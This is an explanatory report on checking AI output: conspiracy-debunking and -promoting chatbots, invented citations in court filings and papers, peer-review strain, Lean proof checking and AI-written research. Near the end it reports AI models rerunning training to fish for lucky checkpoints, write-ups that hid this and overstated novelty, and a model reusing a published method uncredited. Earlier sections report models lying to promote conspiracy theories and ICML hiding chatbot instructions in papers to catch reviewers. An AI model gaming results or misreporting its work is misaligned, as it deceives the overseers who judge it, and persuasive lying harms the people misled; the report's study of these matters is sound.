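In *Just the Facts*, the same three researchers repeated the experiment with 2,193 people, changing one feature at a time. In the standard version, belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. Telling participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presenting the conversation as a debate, or halving the length of the AI's replies made no clear difference, but each comparison could detect only a fairly large difference, of about six or seven points. When the AI had to persuade without facts or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

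A second experiment used the newer GPT-5.2 and had a control group that discussed something else. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about the theory and by 1.4 in the control group. A single message tailored to the person's reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

In these results, 23.1% of people who began on the "true" side of the scale ended on the "false" side after a conversation, compared with 1.5% of the control group. That is roughly one extra person persuaded for every four or five conversations, or for every six or seven single messages. The conversations and messages take no expert time unless someone checks what the AI wrote.

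The AI does rely on experts' earlier work, because its evidence against an old conspiracy theory comes largely from investigations and fact-checks that people wrote. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested the AI when little such work existed, within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk, an American political activist. Conversations with the AI reduced belief by about seven points more than an unrelated chat. A plain list of the known facts had an effect of only about one point in both cases.

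Because so little was known about the man who shot at Trump, the AI relied less on evidence and more on advice to be patient and consult good sources. Two months later, people who had talked to it were less likely to suspect a cover-up of a second attempt on Trump's life. The Kirk conversations had no clear effect on beliefs about a later mass shooting.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand took part in all of these studies, so replications by other groups would be especially useful. The participants were also online survey takers who completed the whole conversation. A person who believes a conspiracy theory has little reason to start such a conversation at home, so getting believers to read the AI's replies could be expensive, even if producing them costs almost nothing.

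### Persuading people of false claims

AI can strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had an AI model argue for or against it. When they used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards they had removed, belief rose by 13.6 points if the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points if it argued against. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant. Participants rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory.

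The table shows what happened when the researchers told various models to promote the theory. Except where noted, the models had permission to lie.

| Model told to promote the theory | Change in belief (points) | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | 5.9% |
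| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so an AI company can build a model that resists this use, but the other models' results show that companies did not always do so. Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate cut its power to mislead by almost two-thirds without clearly weakening its power to debunk, though someone who wants to spread falsehoods would not give that instruction.

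Accurate statements can also mislead. The conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief, by 10.7 points with the unrestricted GPT-4o and 5.1 points with the version told to be accurate. The flu vaccine post could likewise mislead with the true statement that doctors had reported 500 deaths after vaccination. A fact-checker would find no false sentence and would have to explain what the post left out.

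A second AI conversation that corrected the false claims lowered belief to slightly below its original level. But the correction came immediately, and participants learned that the AI had misled them, which rarely happens outside an experiment. Participants also wrote practice social media posts. Debunking the theory made them much less willing to share posts supporting it. Promoting the theory made little difference to sharing, even with models that had changed people's beliefs, perhaps because people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe.

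Someone also has to check the AI that does the correcting. In *Just the Facts*, a standard conversation contained about 26 factual claims. At five minutes per claim, an expert would need more than two hours to check one conversation, far longer than the conversation itself. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 95,707 claims to check across three of their experiments, which at the same rate would take one person about 8,000 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work. They checked the claims with another AI system, which earlier research had found to agree well with human fact-checkers.

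By that measure, 4.5% of the ordinary GPT-4o's claims were false even when it was debunking. This is higher than the rate the fact-checker found in 2024, though the methods differ too much for a direct comparison. An organisation could have people check a random sample to estimate the error rate, but this would not catch every error. It could also publish one checked answer to a common claim, so that a single check serves many readers, but the answer would be less tailored to each of them.

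### The capacity of fact-checking organisations

The organisations that could do this checking are small, and many are losing money. The International Fact-Checking Network surveyed its members in February 2026, and 141 organisations in 71 countries replied. About 62% had ten or fewer full-time employees, and three-quarters had budgets under $500,000. In 2025, 38% cut full-time staff, up from 15% the year before, while the share that added staff fell from 43% to 23%.

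Much of the loss comes from decisions by funders. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. According to the Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025), nearly 160 projects, about a third of the world's active ones, were then in Meta's programme. The programme's average share of fact-checkers' revenue fell from 45.5% in 2024 to 34.3% in 2025. The closure of the American aid agency USAID also reduced media funding in many countries. Only 23% of the fact-checking organisations called their finances sustainable, and 9% said they were in crisis.

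PolitiFact (2026) reports that ten fact-checking outlets opened in 2025 and three times as many closed, though projects remain active in 116 countries. Such counts can miss fact-checking that continues without the label. The editor of The Dispatch, an American news site, told the Duke Reporters' Lab for its *2026 census* (2026) that the site still published articles containing fact-checks but had not labelled them.

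The survey asked about money and staff but did not count false claims, so these findings don't show that fact-checkers have more of them to deal with. Half of the organisations called deepfakes and other synthetic media a major challenge, but this may reflect the difficulty of checking the material as much as its volume. The share of organisations covering each topic fell, most sharply for climate science and historical claims. Having fewer staff could explain this decline even if the number of false claims had stayed the same.

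In 2025, 62% of fact-checkers also reported a larger audience. That reduces the work per reader, but the survey cannot show how many of the new readers believed the claims. More than half of the organisations had built AI tools into their work, mostly for research and translation, and only 5% used no AI, down from 20% a year earlier. About 73% expected AI to play a supporting role over the next three years, and 6% expected it to take the lead.

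## Invented references in court filings and scientific papers

Court filings and scientific papers list the sources they rely on. Such a list used to show that the writer had at least found the sources, but an AI system can write one without finding any.

### How a language model invents a source

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece of text. Haber explains in *The Invisible Ripple Effect* that it matches patterns and does not retrieve verified facts. Citations have a rigid format that the model has seen many thousands of times, so it nearly always gets the format right. A famous case appears often enough in the training text for the model to reproduce its volume and page number. For an obscure case, the model may fill in a typical name, court and numbers. It produces a wrong number in the same way as a right one, so the reader sees no sign of doubt.

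In February 2026, the federal judge Katherine Polk Failla traced an invented citation in her ruling on *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a trademark dispute. A defendant's lawyer had cited an appeal called *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C., LLC* at "908 F.3d 49", which means page 49 of volume 908 in a series of published federal opinions. That page belongs to an opinion upholding a criminal conviction. His citation for the earlier ruling in the same supposed case leads to a dispute about dog clubs and pet stores. The lawyer had meant to cite a New York consumer-law case whose name begins with Himmelstein. There is a real *Himmelstein v. Comcast*, but it has a different citation and concerns credit reports. The lawyer called the citation a clerical error, but Failla concluded that he had used AI to produce it and had not checked it.

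Many AI tools now search a database before they answer. Searching helps because it gives the model real documents to work from, but the model can still misread them or cite the wrong one. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues which found that legal research tools of this kind hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, though the tools tested are now old.

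Free chatbots have not improved steadily. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. The early GPT-4o models hallucinated a much smaller share of their citations than GPT-3.5, but the share rose again to 6.57% with the later GPT-5.1. At that rate, a filing with thirty citations would contain about two hallucinated ones on average. If the errors were independent, 87% of such filings would contain at least one.

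### Two kinds of bad reference

Liu and colleagues sort the bad citations in real filings into five types. A reader can catch two of them, nonexistent cases and citations that lead to a different case, by looking up the citation. Catching the other three requires the text of the opinion, because the error is a wrong page number, an inaccurate quotation, or a case that does not support the claim.

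Suppose a clerk has to check a filing with thirty citations. The times below are assumptions, since nobody seems to have published measurements.

| | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| What the clerk does | Looks up the citation | Finds the opinion and reads the relevant part |
| Time per citation | 2 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Time for thirty citations | 1 hour | 15 hours |

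The clerk has to check all thirty citations, even if only two are bad. Checking an invented case can also take longer than two minutes, because a failed search does not prove that the case doesn't exist. Many opinions are available only in paid databases, and some are not in those either. But once the clerk has searched properly, there is little left to argue about, whereas a lawyer accused of misdescribing a real case can reply that the judge has read it too narrowly.

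A false account of a real case also takes more work to correct than an invented case. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in his filing did not exist. The cases were real, so he removed the quotation marks but left his inaccurate account of the cases in place. The court ordered the lawyer, who chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI, to pay $2,500.

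The Ninth Circuit, the US appeals court for the western states, has ruled that lawyers must do more than look up citations. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, it suspended two immigration lawyers in June 2026 and wrote that a competent lawyer "must also read and reason".

### Counting the court cases

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, keeps the best-known count, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It lists decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with a few where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It leaves out fake citations that no court discussed.

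On 10 October 2026 the database contained 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them from the United States. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the American entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). Of the lawyers' entries, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 a payment, with a median of $3,000.

These numbers are small compared with the courts' caseload. American federal courts alone had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025, according to Liu and colleagues. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) counted more than 225 federal cases involving AI errors in the first quarter of 2026. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) calls the recorded cases a drop in the ocean, and suggests the total would probably still be relatively small if undetected cases were included.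 The burden on courts therefore comes more from the time a single case can take than from the number of cases.

### What one set of errors cost

A spring 2026 decision by a federal court in Alabama contains an unusually good record of the time spent dealing with invented citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$55K Sanctions Related in Part to AI-Hallucination-Filled Court Filings* (2026) reproduces much of the decision, in *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort Condo. Owners Ass'n*. In July 2025, after a trial, the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a response that cited nonexistent cases and misdescribed others. Judge Terry Moorer noticed problems and began to check. The defence lawyers also noticed and asked the court to strike the response and punish the lawyer who wrote it.

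The court then confirmed the defence's accusations and checked every other citation in the document, finding misstatements that the defence had missed. The judge twice ordered the lawyer to explain himself. The lawyer filed many responses without fully correcting the errors, came to the first hearing unprepared, and repeatedly asked to postpone later ones.

The defence team spent 218.9 hours on the misstatements. The judge found this reasonable because the court had spent "a similar amount of time" on them. Together they spent about 440 hours, or eleven working weeks for one person. The lawyer had to pay the defence $55,597 for its hours, but the award did not cover the court's time.

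Most of this time probably went on motions, orders, hearings and the lawyer's replies rather than on finding the errors. Reading thirty citations takes 15 hours in the example above, and even a much longer document would not take 219. Similarly, in *Flycatcher*, another defendant's lawyer had identified at least thirteen nonexistent cases and eight false quotations within two days of receiving the brief. Failla's final ruling came more than seven months later, after the offending lawyer had filed two more documents with false citations. Both lawyers behaved unusually badly, so these cases show how much time invented citations can take up but are a poor guide to the typical amount.

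Errors also take judges away from the disputes before them. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) quotes New York magistrate judge Lee Dunst, who found five nonexistent cases in one motion. He then had to study the law on lawyers' misuse of AI instead of "resolving a routine matter of civil procedure".

### Making the filer pay

American courts mostly rely on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which a lawyer who files a document certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. A court can punish a breach, but only as far as needed to deter the lawyer and others from repeating it. In *Flycatcher*, Judge Failla went as far as entering judgment against the lawyer's client because the lawyer had ignored repeated warnings.

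Unlike a fine, an award of legal fees compensates the opponent as well as punishing the filer, and opponents have learned to ask for one. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes an order to pay for the time spent identifying fabricated citations as well as for the motion that followed. In October 2026 a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his errors, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The details match *Flycatcher*. The judge said the lawyer had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect, so recovering the money took further work. In March a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $15,000 each and also made them pay their opponents' fees and double costs, as reported in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyers Citing Nonexistent Cases Ordered to Pay Opponents'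 Attorney Fees, Double Costs* (2026).

Opponents who fail to notice invented references may not recover their legal fees. In a Californian appeal, *Noland v. Land of the Free*, 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025) reports that the court fined the lawyer $10,000 but refused to award fees to the other side, which had apparently learned of the problem from the court. Since then, courts have used stronger language about lawyers who miss their opponents' fakes, according to the ABA Journal. This gives lawyers good reason to check every filing they receive, including the great majority that contain no invented cases. Fee awards don't cover that work, and clients presumably pay for it.

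Fee awards also work badly against people who have no money. People without lawyers are the largest group in the American entries, and many use free or low-cost AI tools because they cannot afford a lawyer. The Volokh Conspiracy's *If You Can Afford ChatGPT, You Can Afford Sanctions for Filing Motions* (2025) covers a Michigan case in which the court had excused the plaintiffs from paying filing fees. The judge acknowledged that a fine might be ineffective, but noted that one plaintiff paid about $20 a month for ChatGPT. California Courts Newsroom's *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a California court ordered a couple without a lawyer to pay the other side's fees for an entire appeal.

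### Whether penalties have reduced the count

The number of recorded cases has not fallen. Bloomberg Government, Haber, Charlotin's own page and Vaquill each give the database's total on a different date, so its growth rate can be estimated.

| Date | Decisions in the database | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | – |
| 1 March 2026 | 979 | 4.3 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 6.2 |
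| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

In December 2025, Charlotin was adding five or six decisions a day, up from two or three in September. The total has tripled since December, but the daily rate has hardly changed. This may be because the problem has stopped growing, or because one researcher can add only so many cases a day. He told Bloomberg Government that the work was starting to feel "a bit too much".

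Invented citations by American lawyers, the group that sanctions ought to deter most, show no sign of declining. Vaquill counted 4 entries for this group in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Part of the increase may come from judges and opponents checking filings more carefully. More lawyers also use AI each year, so the share of AI-assisted filings with invented cases could have fallen while the number rose.

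Scholars disagree about whether sanctions work. Rodriguez (2026) reviewed Rule 11 decisions on AI errors and concluded that judges apply the rule inconsistently and it has failed to deter lawyers. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, treats law as a field where penalties are severe enough to keep people checking. The rising count fits Rodriguez's conclusion better, though nobody can observe how many lawyers would have filed fake references without the threat of a penalty.

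Penalties might affect the two kinds of error differently, as a rough calculation suggests. Two of the defence lawyers in *Heimkes* charged $205 an hour. At that rate, looking up thirty citations costs $205 of a lawyer's time, and reading them costs $3,075. If the penalty is $3,000, looking them up is worth the cost when the chance of punishment is above 7%, but reading them all would not be, even if punishment were certain. Lawyers also care about their reputations and licences, so this understates their reasons to be careful, but they still have less incentive to read citations than to look them up.

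### Invented references in scientific papers

Unlike a court filing, a scientific paper has no opposing lawyer who is paid to check it. Haber mentions an article in the journal *PLOS ONE* that was retracted because nobody could verify 18 of its references, and a Springer Nature textbook on machine learning with about a dozen made-up or faulty citations.

The widest audits come from GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and invented citations, and so gains from publicity about both. Its software searches for each reference online, and people then examine those it cannot match. Cao cites its check of 300 papers submitted to the 2026 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. At least 50 of them, or one in six, contained fabricated citations that the three to five experts reviewing each paper had missed.

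Many submissions never appear at a conference, so accepted papers give a better idea of what reaches readers. In January 2026 GPTZero reported about 100 invented references in roughly 50, or about 1%, of the 4,841 papers it scanned from NeurIPS 2025, another leading conference. If each paper had 40 references, about one reference in 2,000 would be invented. GPTZero has a commercial interest, so its examples deserve close scrutiny, but anyone can search for a listed title to see whether it exists. It is harder to tell whether AI invented a reference or a person garbled a real one. The audits did not test whether the real sources supported the claims they were cited for.

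An invented reference shows that the authors did not read that source, though it does not prove that the paper's results are wrong, as the NeurIPS organisers pointed out. A reviewer who finds one has good reason to doubt the rest of the paper and needs to read it more slowly.

### Rules at arXiv and the conferences

arXiv, the website where most machine-learning researchers post their papers before review, has since January 2023 held authors responsible for everything in a paper, including incorrect references, whatever tool produced them. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped taking review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. AI had made such papers easy to produce in large numbers. The rule protects arXiv's volunteer moderators, but it leaves the work of judging these papers to reviewers elsewhere.

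For its 2026 meeting, ICLR required authors and reviewers to disclose their use of language models, and warned that it could reject the papers of those who did not. For someone who needs the publication, rejection is a heavier penalty than a small fine, but unlike a fee award, it does not compensate reviewers for their time.

### The strain on reviewing

Peer review was under pressure even without invented references. At ICLR, several reviewers assess each paper, and an *area chair* weighs their reviews and helps decide whether to accept it. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, found that submissions to the conference rose by 59.8% from 2024 to 2025 while the number of area chairs rose by 31.9%, so the average load per area chair grew from 11.6 submissions to 14.1. The pattern was the same at NeurIPS.

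The list of reviewers more than doubled over the same year because ICLR had introduced a rule requiring authors to review other people's papers. There were nominally more reviewers per submission than before. But the rule did not cover area chairs, and having more reviewers does not help them reconcile conflicting reviews. Some of the new reviewers were presumably less experienced or less willing, which could make an area chair's job harder.

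AI is only one cause of the growth in submissions. Machine learning was attracting more researchers, money and students every year long before chatbots could draft a paper, and submissions to ICLR were already rising quickly. The figures don't show how much of the growth comes from AI-written papers and how much from a larger field.

The effect of AI is easier to see in fields where the rate of publication was previously steady. Cao cites work by Suchak and colleagues on papers that search NHANES, a large American health survey, for a link between one factor and one disease. The number of such papers was stable for nearly a decade, then rose about 47-fold around the time language models became widely available. In a follow-up, Maupin and colleagues found hundreds of papers that tested the same factor-disease pairs, and this duplication rose 17-fold between 2022 and 2024. These papers may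 take up reviewers' time and add little even if all their sources are real.

Some reviewers have responded to the load by using AI themselves. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells detection software, estimated that AI had fully written 21% of the roughly 76,000 reviews for ICLR 2026. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the company's detector. ICML, a third large conference, obtained stronger evidence in 2026. Its organisers hid instructions in the papers they sent to reviewers, directing chatbots to include particular phrases in the review. They rejected 497 papers linked to reviewers who had agreed not to use AI but whose reviews contained the phrases. This method does not rely on writing style, but it catches only people who give the whole file to a chatbot and don't edit the result much.

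An AI-written review may still be good, and neither method measured quality. But an area chair who suspects that nobody read the paper has to read it more carefully, and area chairs are the group whose numbers have not kept up.

### What automatic checking can catch

A computer can look up thirty references in seconds, so invented sources should be among the easiest AI errors to stop. Charlotin offers an automatic reference checker. Liu and colleagues tested how far such checking can go. They inserted errors of all five types into excerpts from real appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers commonly used AI, and asked AI models to find the errors. The best system used GPT-5, a 2025 model, and could search legal databases and the web before answering.

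| Inserted error | What a checker needs | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | A database | 100% |
| Citation leads to a different case | A database | 97.1% |
| Case does not support the claim | The opinion | 84.0% |
| Quotation is inaccurate | The opinion | 82.6% |
| Page number is wrong | The opinion with official page numbers | 18.2% |

The system also found more than ten mistakes that the original lawyers had made. It did badly on page numbers because free databases often leave them out, so better access to court opinions would probably help more than a better model. Newer models may do better on the other errors.

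Automatic checking can therefore remove nearly all invented cases and catch most misdescribed ones. The errors it misses are the ones that take people longest to find. If a filing misdescribes six real cases, a system that catches 84% will miss about one, and a clerk who wants to be sure of finding it still has to read every opinion the system passed. False alarms also take time to check. If the system wrongly flagged 10% of sound citations, a filing with thirty good ones would leave the clerk three to read, which would take an hour and a half instead of the 15 hours needed to read all thirty.

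Software that only looks up sources could also make the remaining errors harder to notice, since a reader may take a working link as proof that somebody read the source. Wiki Education found that sources that failed to support the text were already far more common on Wikipedia than invented ones. In scientific papers, checking whether a source supports a claim can require a specialist, and the source may be behind a paywall.

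The lawyer in *Flycatcher* told the court he had put his brief through three rounds of AI review. He blamed the automatic checks for introducing the false citations, an explanation Failla did not believe. By his own account, he never checked the citations himself, although he could have used Westlaw, a legal database, at a bar association library. He said he hadn't had time to go.

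## Experts judging research and arguments made by AI

A search can show whether a cited source exists, but when an AI system produces a new theorem or experiment, experts have to judge the work itself. *Oversight of AI* means that people judge whether the work and conduct of AI systems are acceptable and can act on that judgment. The closest existing example of overseeing highly capable AI is that some mathematicians and machine-learning researchers now assess results they could not have produced.

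### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by one of its unreleased models. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Less than a day later it withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error, such as a plus in place of a minus, had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

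Three out of 722 is 0.4%, and the number had not grown five weeks later. But the count includes only errors that somebody noticed, and the papers are hard to read. Seven mathematicians with long experience of computer-checked proofs call most of the write-ups impenetrable in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). On the social network Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a prediction that people will eventually read, understand and, where necessary, fix the proofs, but that this will take time.

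About 45% of the manuscripts came with code that lets a computer check at least part of the mathematics, and about 400 did not. If a specialist needed 20 hours to check each of those 400, the total would be about 8,000 hours, or four years of full-time work. The 20-hour figure is a guess, and a difficult paper could take far longer.

### How Lean checks a proof

The code was written for Lean, a programming language and *proof assistant* (a program for writing and checking proofs). Taylor (2026) chose Lean mainly for its library, Mathlib, which already contains a large body of checked mathematics. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor also gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own results in Lean.

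A proof in Lean has to account for every step, including those that a journal proof leaves for the reader to fill in. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the user first defines an even number as one that equals 2k for some whole number k. The user then starts with two even numbers, 2k and 2m, and must supply a whole number whose double is their sum. If the user supplies k + m, Lean confirms that 2k + 2m = 2(k + m), using rules of arithmetic already proved in its library. If the user supplies k + m + 1, the two sides differ and Lean rejects the proof.

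A small part of the program, called the *kernel*, makes the final check that each step follows, by fixed rules, from definitions, earlier theorems or *axioms*, which are statements accepted without proof. Good writing does not affect the result. The three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean code, and a complete Lean proof would have failed at the wrong sign.

Lean code can still look like a proof without being one. Someone could add the desired theorem as an axiom and "prove" it in one line, or leave the file with the main theorem out of the check. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore covers whether the code compiles (runs through Lean without errors), whether the check includes the main proof, and whether the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. Lean itself has also had a *soundness bug*, a fault that can cause Lean to accept a false theorem, and may have others.

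These checks require knowledge of the software but little mathematics, though they can require a powerful computer. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its models had written a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), was the last item on a well-known list of 100 theorems to formalise. The proof was 13 million lines long, and a person reading 100 lines an hour full time would have needed 65 years to read it. When Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had been working on his own Lean proof, tried to compile it, his computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

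### What people still have to check

Lean checks that a proof proves a particular formal statement. The Lean manual warns that this is meaningful only if the formal statement matches its intended meaning in ordinary mathematics, and someone has to judge whether it does.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line example of a theorem mistranslated into Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A careless translation makes the same claim about Lean's "natural numbers", which include zero. The translated statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though nobody could prove it.

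People usually notice a mistake that makes a statement too strong, like this one, because the proof fails. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous. If a translation accidentally required n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, no number would qualify, so the theorem would be trivial to prove. Lean would accept the proof, and only someone who read the statement would notice the problem.

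Sometimes the formal statement is correct but covers less than the paper does. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code for about 38 did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, in full generality, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. Xena calls the corollary impressive in itself, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily think Lean had confirmed the whole conjecture.

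Comparing the two statements is usually quick for a mathematician who knows Lean, but it can take much longer if Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. A draft statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the crucial definitions. Reading those at 100 lines an hour would take 56 hours. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have broken it.

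Lean also doesn't check whether a result is worth having. In 2026 a company used AI to complete a Lean proof about sphere packing that a group of mathematicians was already working on. The group found the AI's code so hard to clean up that it discarded the code and continued with its own version, still with plenty of help from AI. Nobody had seriously doubted the theorem, so the group wanted code that other mathematicians could understand and build on. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes mathematicians advising OpenAI, who called the release of the company's manuscripts "the beginning, not the completion".

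A correct proof also doesn't settle who deserves credit for the ideas in it. In August, experts quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) accused OpenAI of breaking academic norms in an earlier set of results. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. Resolving such a dispute requires people who know the earlier literature well, and it can take up their time even when every theorem is true.

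### Cheap certainty about a surprising result

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is the best example of what a mechanical check can save. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem in which each variable must be set to true or false so that every condition on a list is met. Each condition involves up to three variables. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Faster methods than trying them all were already known, but the hypothesis held that the time any method needs must still grow exponentially with n. Computer scientists relied on it to argue that many other problems were hard.

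On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI, with a machine-checked Lean proof. Anthropic posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The title means that the exponent grows more slowly than n, the number of variables. If the exponent were the square root of n, a formula with 100 variables would take about 2¹⁰ steps to solve, or roughly a thousand.

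A refutation of the exponential time hypothesis would normally meet strong disbelief, and specialists would have to search a long and unfamiliar argument for the mistake. Because this one had a Lean proof, a sceptic could concentrate on whether the formal statement defined 3-SAT and running time correctly. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Without the Lean proof, they might still have been looking for an error at that stage. Experts also have to work out what remains of the many results that assumed the hypothesis.

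Lean was similarly decisive when OpenAI announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, have solutions that break down after a finite time. The written proof is mostly incomprehensible, but because of the Lean version, Avigad and colleagues have little doubt that the result is correct. In both cases a computer did the part of the work that usually takes experts the most time.

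### Research that no program can check

Machine learning has no equivalent of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A program can measure how well a trained model performs, but it can't judge whether the experiment was sensible or whether the conclusion follows.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of graphics processor time each to invent a new way of training language models. Epoch compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Adjusted for how much it slowed training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

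The write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had rerun nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average beat a typical run by about 1.5 points, even if nothing has improved. Fable 5's working notes described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also made the methods sound newer than they were.

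Someone who read only the write-ups could not have discovered most of this. Epoch's researchers had to check every result, read the models' transcripts and know the earlier literature. When they gave the task to GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the human paper in training, it scored higher with a partial copy of the published method and didn't say where the idea came from. A reviewer who didn't know that method might have credited Astra with the idea. The test covers only one training method, so it can't show how often AI write-ups mislead in general.

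A test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave experts a better chance of spotting bad work. The researchers took the central questions of two papers that were unpublished at the time, and gave AI agents six days and $3,000 in model usage to answer each one. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if for a leading conference. One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be separated and adjusted by changing its weights. The other was how to raise an alarm when a model for analysing tables of data becomes unreliable because the data have changed.

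The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent working on the alarm tried six approaches, dropped them all within 14 hours, and then argued that no alarm of the desired kind could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The paper did offer an alternative alarm that beat existing ones on artificial data, but its score fell from 0.76 on that data to 0.60 on real data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The other reviewer, David Africa, thought the agent that wrote the personality paper had hand-picked the traits it tested and chosen its methods after seeing results.

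Neither agent appears to have cheated. They reported negative results honestly and supplied code to reproduce their figures. But the reviewers struggled to work out what the agents had done, because the papers were dense, full of qualifications and cluttered with irrelevant detail. Even after Kirgis and colleagues had asked the agents to rewrite the papers more accessibly, Nguyen could not quickly tell what mattered.

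Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers because the grading took days and required experts on each question. The reviewers had also spent months on the same questions beforehand, which almost no reviewer of an AI-written paper will have done. Ordinary peer review is much less dependable. When the NeurIPS conference gave the same submissions to two separate committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

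Bias may have affected the result. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approaches, and some of the researchers running the test were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. However, the published reviews list specific faults that other experts can look up, so bias is unlikely to explain both rejections. Another limitation is that the main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, which is no longer among the best models, although a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in similar ways.

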